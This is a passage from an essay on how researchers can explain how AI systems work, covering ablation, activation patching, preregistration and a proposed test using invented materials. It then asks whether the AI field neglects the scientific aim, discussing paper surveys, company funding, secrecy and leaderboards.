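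Deleting any training data leaves a network with less to learn from, so deletion experiments need a control that removes the same amount of data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes deleting sentences that seemed to teach a grammatical pattern indirectly, then retraining from the same starting point. For all 15 patterns studied, accuracy fell more than after deleting an equally large random group of sentences.

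### Removing parts of a network

Neurologists learn about the brain from patients who have lost one ability and kept others, and researchers can study a network in a similar way by damaging it on purpose. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split the adjustable numbers of a language model into components and ranked them by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when a component changes. Changing a component that the model needs for one memorised passage greatly raises the loss on that passage but hardly affects the loss on other text, so the component's curvature is low when averaged over a large amount of text. A component that the model uses all the time has higher average curvature.

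Merullo and colleagues removed the components with the lowest curvature from a model. It kept only 3 to 16 per cent of its ability to recite passages word for word, but 95 to 106 per cent of its scores on logic. It also kept 93 to 99 per cent of its ability to answer questions about a text it was given, but only 74 to 86 per cent when it had to recall the facts. Its mathematics scores fell unexpectedly, to between 66 and 74 per cent of their original level. The researchers suggest that arithmetic depends on narrow, specialised parts of the network, even when the model has not memorised the particular sum.

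One such result cannot establish that mathematics and logic use separate machinery, because mathematics may simply be easier to damage. Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a second patient with the reverse pattern. Here, researchers would look for components whose removal damages logic and spares mathematics. Even if they found them, they would know only which parts each ability needs, not how those parts produce it.

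### Swapping activity inside a network

A more precise method, activation patching, changes what one part of a network does at one moment. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method using two landmarks.

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and record its internal activity.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum text again, but at one layer and one word, replace the activity with the recording from the Eiffel Tower text.

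If the model now answers "Paris", swapping the activity at that place was enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the information that determined the answer was somewhere else. Researchers repeat the swap at other layers and words to map where the answer comes from.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used patching to follow up Anthropic's discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before it began the second line of a couplet. They first trained a probe, a simple program, to guess the coming rhyme from a network's activity at the line break. This worked for the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tried. From the probe results alone, a researcher would have concluded that all three plan their rhymes at the line break.

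The researchers then replaced the models' activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme 63 per cent of the time (margin of error 48 to 78 per cent). Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched. These two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Their activity at the line break contained information about the rhyme but had almost no effect on it.

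Ma and Rui also looked for the parts of Gemma that carry the rhyme to the line break, testing attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Replacing one head at a time had no measurable effect, but replacing five together produced the other rhyme 46 per cent of the time. A researcher who tested heads only one at a time could easily have concluded that none of them mattered.

### Exploring and confirming

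Ma and Rui tried every layer, and their 63 per cent comes from the best one. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, so a repeat at that layer with new rhymes might give a smaller figure. The contrast between the models is less affected by this problem, since the other two stayed near zero at every layer. Trying every layer is exploratory research, which searches results for a hypothesis. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis that the researchers fixed beforehand, using data that did not suggest it.

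The distinction between exploring data and testing a hypothesis matters because patterns can arise by chance. Suppose a researcher examines 20 parts of a network, none of which has any effect, using independent tests that each have a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the researcher then writes the paper as though they had predicted that result, readers will trust it too much. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) discusses this practice, known as hypothesising after the results are known. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they see the data.

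AI researchers particularly need preregistration because they can easily try another prompt without readers of the paper knowing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which they disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried and on which models, and state in advance the outcome they will measure, the statistical test they will use and the smallest effect they would count as meaningful. Researchers need to set a smallest effect because they can also easily test a model on a very large number of questions. On a million two-choice questions, a score of 50.1 per cent would be statistically distinguishable from guessing, but the difference would be too small to matter.

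A few researchers already work this way. For *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks that model fluids, the software kept the final test data locked unless the plan was on record and unchanged. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every prediction made in advance, including those that failed or could not be scored.

### Two hundred invented materials

Researchers could use these methods to turn Levesque's XYZZY example into a full experiment. Take the question "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of zelkite. What was made of zelkite?" There is no such material, so the model has to rely on what it has just read. It sees one of two facts first:

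- Relevant: zelkite is 98 per cent air.
- Irrelevant: zelkite comes in boxes that are 98 per cent air.

Both facts contain the same striking words, but only the relevant one describes the material. A model that uses the facts should answer "the table" after reading the relevant one and have no basis for choosing after reading the irrelevant one. A model that works by word association should answer "the ball" both times, because people pump up balls, and so "air" is associated more with "ball" than with "table".

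The researchers write 200 such questions about different materials, objects and accidents. They check that people given the relevant fact agree on the answers. They also give the model the key words and the two objects without the sentence, to see which object it associates with the words. They choose the questions so that this association favors the right object in 100 and the wrong object in the other 100. The model answers each question once after the relevant fact and once after the irrelevant fact, in separate conversations. After the irrelevant fact, the correct answer is still the one that the relevant fact supports. Ideal versions of the three possible strategies would score as follows.

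| Strategy | Relevant fact, association right (of 100) | Relevant fact, association wrong (of 100) | Relevant fact, total (of 200) | Irrelevant fact, total (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Word association | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Using the fact | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

On a test of n questions with two possible answers each, a guesser gets n/2 right on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √n/2. For 200 questions, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7, so roughly 96 guessers in 100 will score within two standard deviations, between 86 and 114. For 20 questions, the average is 10 and two standard deviations is 4 or 5, so a lucky guesser could get 14 right and seem to know something.

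The 200 questions must also differ in more than their invented names. If the researchers wrote ten sentences and reused each with 20 names, the model might get all 20 versions of a sentence right or wrong together. A model that guessed would then score 100, give or take 63.

The totals do not distinguish guessing from word association, so the test depends on the column where association points to the wrong object. The researchers could announce beforehand that 80 or more correct answers in that column would support the use of facts, 20 or fewer would support association, and anything between would support neither. Suppose a model scored 95 where association helped and 45 where it misled. Its total of 140 is far higher than guessing could produce, and a careless researcher would call that understanding. But under the announced rule, the 45 supports neither explanation. Most likely, the model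 uses both the fact and the association, and often follows the association when they conflict.

Suppose instead that a model scores 190. Its answers depend on the fact, and the researchers can look inside the model to find out how. They would first use spare questions to find a promising layer, then run the following test on the 200 using only that layer.

1. Give the model "Zelkite is 98 per cent air" and the question about the ball, and record its activity at the word "zelkite" in the question.
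2. Change "air" to "lead". The model should now answer "the ball".
3. Run the lead version again, with the activity from step 1 in place at "zelkite". If the answer changes to "the table", that activity carries something the answer depends on.
4. As a control, repeat step 3 with activity from a version in which zelkite is 98 per cent iron. The answer should stay "the ball". If any replacement changes it, step 3 proves nothing about air.
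5. Tell the model again that zelkite is 98 per cent lead, but ask whether a block of zelkite would sink in water, and put the activity from step 1 in place at "zelkite". The answer should change from yes to no.

Step 5 distinguishes two mechanisms that steps 1 to 4 cannot. The activity at "zelkite" might describe the material as light and flimsy, or it might only push the model towards the word "table". A description should affect the model's answer to any question about the material, but a push towards "table" should not affect its answer about sinking. If nothing changes at step 3, the model may still be using the fact but holding it somewhere else, as Qwen and Llama did with their rhymes.

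### What such tests cannot settle

An experiment can only distinguish between explanations that somebody has thought of. The psychologists in 2007 had controlled for several rivals to their theory about babies, but not for the bounce. Likewise, a model might pass the zelkite test by using a strategy that nobody has thought of and that predicts the same scores. A failure can also mislead, because a model might have the ability but fail for another reason, such as the length of the instructions.

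The hardest question is whether a mechanism found in a machine is also the one in people. People would probably do about as well on the zelkite questions as a good model, so researchers could not tell from the scores alone whether the two work alike. They also cannot swap activity in a person's brain between one run and the next. Ma and Rui's three networks all write rhyming couplets, but one does it differently from the others. If networks of the same general type can differ like this, a person may well differ from all of them.

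If a machine does a task differently from people, that would not mean it lacks the ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2026) criticises researchers who deny that a model's strategy is genuine competence merely because people use a different one. Whether the difference matters depends on the researcher's aim. The machine's strategy shows one way to use a fact, which is useful for understanding how intelligence is possible in any system, but it provides only a hypothesis about human thought.

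Researchers can test that hypothesis on people by checking its other predictions. If people also build a short description of the material, they should answer a new question about it almost as fast as the first, and they should get worse at both if they have to remember several materials at once. Agreement on such details would be better evidence than agreement on scores, though still not proof. Wang and colleagues propose a similar test of their own result. They do not claim that children learn as their networks did, but they suggest teaching people an invented language to see whether evidence from other verbs affects them too.

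## Whether the field neglects the scientific aim, and why

Levesque thinks too few AI researchers care how intelligent behaviour comes about. People could partly check this by counting the papers that try to explain it. Nobody seems to have done so, but several researchers have counted related things, such as how many papers state a hypothesis or which qualities researchers praise in their own work.

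### What AI papers try to do

Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, classified 150 of the 160 papers from the main American AI conference of 1990 in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1991). He left out ten that he did not understand or that did not fit his categories. Only 25 of the 150, or 17 per cent, stated a hypothesis or a prediction, and four reported a negative result. Most gave an example of the method at work, but only 42 per cent described any trials beyond that example.

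Cohen did not accept "my program works" as a hypothesis, because a determined programmer can get a program to do almost anything, so the statement is unlikely to turn out false. He also left out proofs about a method's worst-case running time, since they don't predict how it will usually perform.

The papers fell into two groups that hardly overlapped. In 104 papers, researchers defined models or algorithms and mostly illustrated them with toy problems. In 37, they described whole systems for realistic tasks. They did both in only eight. Cohen then looked for any sign that the researchers had specific expectations: a hypothesis, a follow-up experiment, or a result they called negative or surprising. He found such signs in five of the eight mixed papers, 22 per cent of the model papers and 11 per cent of the system papers.

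These figures fit poorly with Newell and Simon's idea that every program is an experiment. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had turned the idea into a method: researchers build their hypotheses into programs, run the programs and let the results surprise them. Cohen replied that people can't be surprised unless they expected something, and he found a hypothesis in only two of the system papers.

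Cohen read the papers alone, and nobody checked his judgements. His figures also show that few researchers tested explanations, but they don't show that few wanted explanations. In nearly half of the papers (72), researchers defined or extended a formal model of some behaviour or type of problem, which could well be scientific work. Simon complained three years later that the field's journal had too many theorems, so he and Cohen both found the research of those years unscientific, but for different reasons.

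Three decades later, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values each one expressed. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation (doing well on varied data or tasks) in 89 per cent, efficiency in 84 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. Researchers' understanding was also on their list of values, but it was not among the six most common.

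The difference between performance and understanding is smaller when one counts sentences. Birhane and colleagues printed a random 100 of the sentences they had marked, 19 of them for performance or accuracy and 13 for understanding. But most of the 13 are about understanding methods. Two, for example, are about why batch normalisation works, which Rahimi had accused the field of explaining without evidence. None of the values that appeared in 20 or more sentences was about explaining intelligence.

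Highly cited papers are also an unrepresentative sample, because thousands of people may cite a tool they used, while an explanation of one puzzling result might interest only a few specialists.

Larger surveys use computers to read the papers. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in computer vision emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. Over the decade, understanding became a more common value in abstracts from fields that combine computing with another subject, such as computational biology. The method can detect only what researchers mention in an abstract, and a phrase such as "shed light" may be used to sell a tool as well as to explain something.

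Even researchers who try to explain what trained networks do mostly build tools. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) classified 617 papers in this area with the help of a language model. It found that 77 per cent proposed a new method, while only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) examined research on African languages and found that only 4.3 per cent of the 7,796 sentences describing researchers' contributions concerned new knowledge about people.

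These figures are all shares of a field that has grown enormously. NeurIPS, one of the two conferences that Birhane and colleagues studied, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. Three per cent of those would be about 160 papers, as many as there were in the whole conference that Cohen surveyed. So more people could be pursuing the scientific aim than in 1990, even if its share of the field is much smaller.

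The surveys also use different categories, so they cannot establish whether the scientific aim has become less common. The closest evidence of a trend comes from Birhane and colleagues, who trained a simple program to recognise talk of performance and ran it on NeurIPS papers going back to 1987. Such talk seemed to become gradually more common, though they advised caution about the result.

### A discipline that split up

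Wolfgang Bibel, a German pioneer of automated theorem proving, thinks the scientific aim no longer has a discipline of its own. *On a Scientific Discipline (Once) Named AI* (Bibel, 2018) argues that the founders meant to create a third great natural science, alongside physics and biology. The new science would cover everything to do with information and minds, from how a bee brings nectar back to its hive to how a mathematician finds a proof. Its researchers would study both the physical processes in a nervous system and the functions those processes serve, and would use computers to simulate both.

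According to Bibel, the first AI boom, in the 1980s, diverted the field into applications. Researchers who wanted to understand thinking left in frustration and founded cognitive science. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers noticed how useful computation was and started their own specialities. More than half a dozen disciplines now share the subject, and Bibel thinks the boundaries between them reflect only the history of the communities. As a result, researchers repeat one another's work or lack knowledge that another discipline already has.

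Bibel's example is the Human Brain Project, a European plan to spend about a billion euros simulating the brain on computers. He reports that none of its twelve subprojects mentioned AI and that no leading AI researchers took part. Like Levesque, he thought a record of low-level activity would explain little by itself. AI researchers could have helped to connect the simulated processes with their functions.

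Some of Bibel's history is doubtful. The journal *Cognitive Science* began in 1977 and the Cognitive Science Society in 1979, both before the commercial boom he blames for their founding. Neuroscience did not grow out of AI, and neuroscientists had a large society by 1969.

Bibel also asks readers to imagine chemists and biologists studying protons, which belong to physics, and thinks the idea ridiculous. But chemists study protons whenever they study acids, and biologists study how cells pump protons across membranes to store energy. Several disciplines can share a subject without much harm if their members read one another's work. The Human Brain Project is better evidence for his view, because researchers there apparently did not read work from one another's disciplines.

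If Bibel is right, scientists kept studying how intelligence is possible, with much of the work continuing under other names. Levesque's complaint would then be true of people who call themselves AI researchers but not of science as a whole. The move to other disciplines would still matter if those disciplines lacked something AI researchers have. In 1990 that was mainly skill at building programs, but today it also includes the strongest AI systems, which most psychologists can use but whose inner workings they cannot examine.

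### Goals too vague to test

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, blame the way researchers describe their goals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system with the breadth of human ability, but researchers disagree about what would count as one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this vagueness makes existing bad habits worse. Without a definition of AGI, no experiment can refute the claim that a system is a step towards it.

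They especially worry about papers that mix science with engineering. Suppose a team adds a memory to a network and its benchmark score rises from 70 to 73. That may be enough for an engineer, but a scientist also needs a hypothesis, for example that the memory helps by storing earlier steps in a problem. If so, the gain should disappear on one-step problems, and it should not appear if the team instead makes the network bigger by the same amount. Without these comparisons, a reader cannot tell what caused the improvement, and the team can choose an interpretation afterwards.

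Vague words make this easier. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention researchers who credited a model with "imagination" because it could connect particular objects with their wider visual context. McDermott complained about the same habit in 1976.

That history is evidence against treating the AGI goal as the main cause. Cohen found hypotheses missing in 1990, years before the term AGI came into use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes the problem worse. The evidence is consistent with that, but nobody has compared papers that mention AGI with similar papers that do not. The Dartmouth proposal's goal was no more precise than AGI, yet the proposal was fruitful.

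They argue more convincingly that fashions and incentives can determine a field's goals. For decades most researchers set neural networks aside while companies invested heavily in expert systems. This episode also fits Levesque's "serial silver bulletism". They therefore recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals, both scientific and practical, instead of a single grand one.

### Money, companies and secrecy

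Explanations rarely bring in money directly, and companies now do much of the influential research. Birhane and colleagues recorded who wrote and funded the 100 papers they studied.

| Share of the most cited papers | 2008–09 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an author at a company | 24% | 55% |
| Had an author at a large technology company | 13% | 47% |
| Had any tie to a company, including funding | 45% | 79% |

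They also cite an earlier finding by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed that companies had a smaller share of all papers at the two conferences, about a third in 2019. Companies therefore had a larger share of the most cited papers than of the rest.

Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went to work in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. They also found that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. They put the 2021 AI research budget of American government agencies other than the Defense Department at 1.5 billion dollars, and companies' worldwide spending on AI that year at more than 340 billion, though much of that went on products and acquisitions.

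Companies have reasons to care about performance, but these figures do not show that companies caused researchers to neglect explanation. Hypotheses were already rare in 1990. University researchers also have reasons to prefer tools that other people will use and cite.

Explanatory work also doesn't always need a large budget. Wang and colleagues tested their hypotheses about children's grammar on small networks, and researchers discovered the edge of stability using networks that classify small photographs. But universities cannot afford the same kind of experiment on the strongest models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars, and a researcher who wanted to change its training data and compare the results would have had to pay for at least two training runs.

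Secrecy makes the scientific aim harder to pursue. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had also revised their criteria.

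The missing details are often the ones an explanation needs. Without them, for instance, outsiders cannot apply Chollet's measure of intelligence to a commercial model. They can study models whose weights are public, as Ma and Rui did in their study of rhyming couplets, but they have to hope the secret models work the same way. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme.

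### Scores and leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks systems by their scores on a benchmark. It suits the engineering aim because it lets anyone compare tools without understanding them. Birhane and colleagues note that some reviewers think a paper must present a system that beats all earlier ones. This standard puts researchers with a good explanation but an ordinary score at a disadvantage, and it leaves those with a high score little need to explain it.

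Often the score does not even establish that one system is better than another. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) analyzes results from several fields of machine learning. Most comparisons between the top models lacked the statistical support that "state of the art" implies. Many models with the best average score did not win consistently, or lost their rank after small changes.

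Suppose two equally good systems answer 500 questions, and on 50 of them exactly one system is right. Each should be right on about 25 of those 50, but nearly half the time chance will put one system at least six questions ahead. That lead of more than one percentage point is enough to top many leaderboards. Researchers already have the statistical tools to check whether a lead could be due to chance, so the paper blames institutions rather than a lack of methods.

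Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that ARC, which Chollet designed to measure something more interesting than skill, has become another score to chase. They have a point, since news coverage is mostly about percentage scores. But the contest's organisers have given prizes for papers that explain a new approach, and contestants have to publish their programs to win money. Leaderboards can also provide evidence that serves the scientific aim. Without the Winograd schema contest and the scores that followed it, Levesque's claims about pronouns and knowledge would have been much harder to test.

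### People who do study intelligence

Some institutions are dedicated to the scientific aim. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened in 2013 with $25 million from the National Science Foundation for its first five years. Marr's former collaborator Tomaso Poggio led it. Its members included neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists, the combination Bibel wants.

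Science of Intelligence, a research group in Berlin, began work in 2019 with money from Germany's programme for outstanding research. Its biologists, psychologists, roboticists and philosophers look for principles of intelligence that apply to animals, people and machines. For example, they have given both mice and robots a lockbox, a puzzle whose catches have to be released in the right order.

These centres show that some researchers pursue the scientific aim, but it may still get little of the money. The American centre's first grant was about a quarter of what Altman said it had cost to train GPT-4. Such centres also depend on temporary grants, and the National Science Foundation supports centres of that type for ten years at most.

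Company research is stronger evidence against neglect. Teams at OpenAI and DeepMind published the scaling laws, and Anthropic published its study of rhymes. These companies had practical reasons for the work, but the results are just as useful to science. Scaling laws help companies budget, and seeing how a model reaches an answer gives them a better chance of catching a dangerous answer.

But practical reasons also limit what companies study. They will pay to find out why their own models behave as they do, but they will pay much less to find out how a four-year-old learns not to say "Mom laughed the baby". The complaint that the field neglects the scientific aim is therefore fairer about human intelligence, and about intelligence in general, than about trained networks. Levesque made the complaint in 2013, when hardly any companies studied why their models behave as they do.

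### Whether neglect does harm

Engineers do not seem to have suffered much so far from any neglect of the scientific aim. Bibel thought it very unlikely that learning alone would succeed in theorem proving, and he blamed slow progress on the lack of cooperation between researchers working on networks and those working on logic. Trained networks have since proved famous conjectures, although few of their builders can explain how the networks work.

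*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) assumes that AI does the central tasks of science better than people do. It warns that people would then produce and use more scientific knowledge while becoming less able to understand it, dispute it or decide where it should go. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) similarly warns that AI systems may produce theories that predict accurately but that no person can follow. Scientists could not extend such a theory by analogy or tell when it was about to fail.

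Neglecting the scientific aim of AI is not the only cause of this kind of harm. People could understand how a network works and still not follow the theory it produced, much as a teacher can know how a pupil learns without following the pupil's thesis. But knowing how the system reached a theory would help people judge where to trust it.

Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute are more optimistic. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, November 2026), they ask readers to imagine that visitors from another planet arrive already knowing everything scientists hope to discover. People would have to learn to communicate with the visitors and then to understand their knowledge, which might take generations, and to debate what it meant if some of it did not fit with their own. Kempes and Krakauer think the amount of interesting work might even grow, and that the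 same would be true if the superior intelligence were a machine.

In their view, people who expect machines to replace scientists are thinking only of science's useful products. They offer three cases in which people carried on after a machine outdid them. More people play chess than before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and grandmasters use the programs as coaches. A fast car could finish a marathon in about 12 minutes, but nobody thinks less of a runner who takes just under two hours. Swiss watchmakers survived cheap and more accurate quartz watches by making ever more intricate mechanical ones.

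People value all three activities for their own sake. But someone who is ill wants a cure and will not mind whether a person or a machine found it. If scientists were like watchmakers, a few would keep working for admirers, but governments would have little reason to pay for the rest.

The comparison with visitors is better, because learning what they know would be useful as well as interesting. It also fits the view that trained networks are themselves the thing to study, since every new ability gives scientists something else to explain. But people would have to be able to question the visitors and examine their methods, and most scientists outside the companies cannot now do that with the strongest models.
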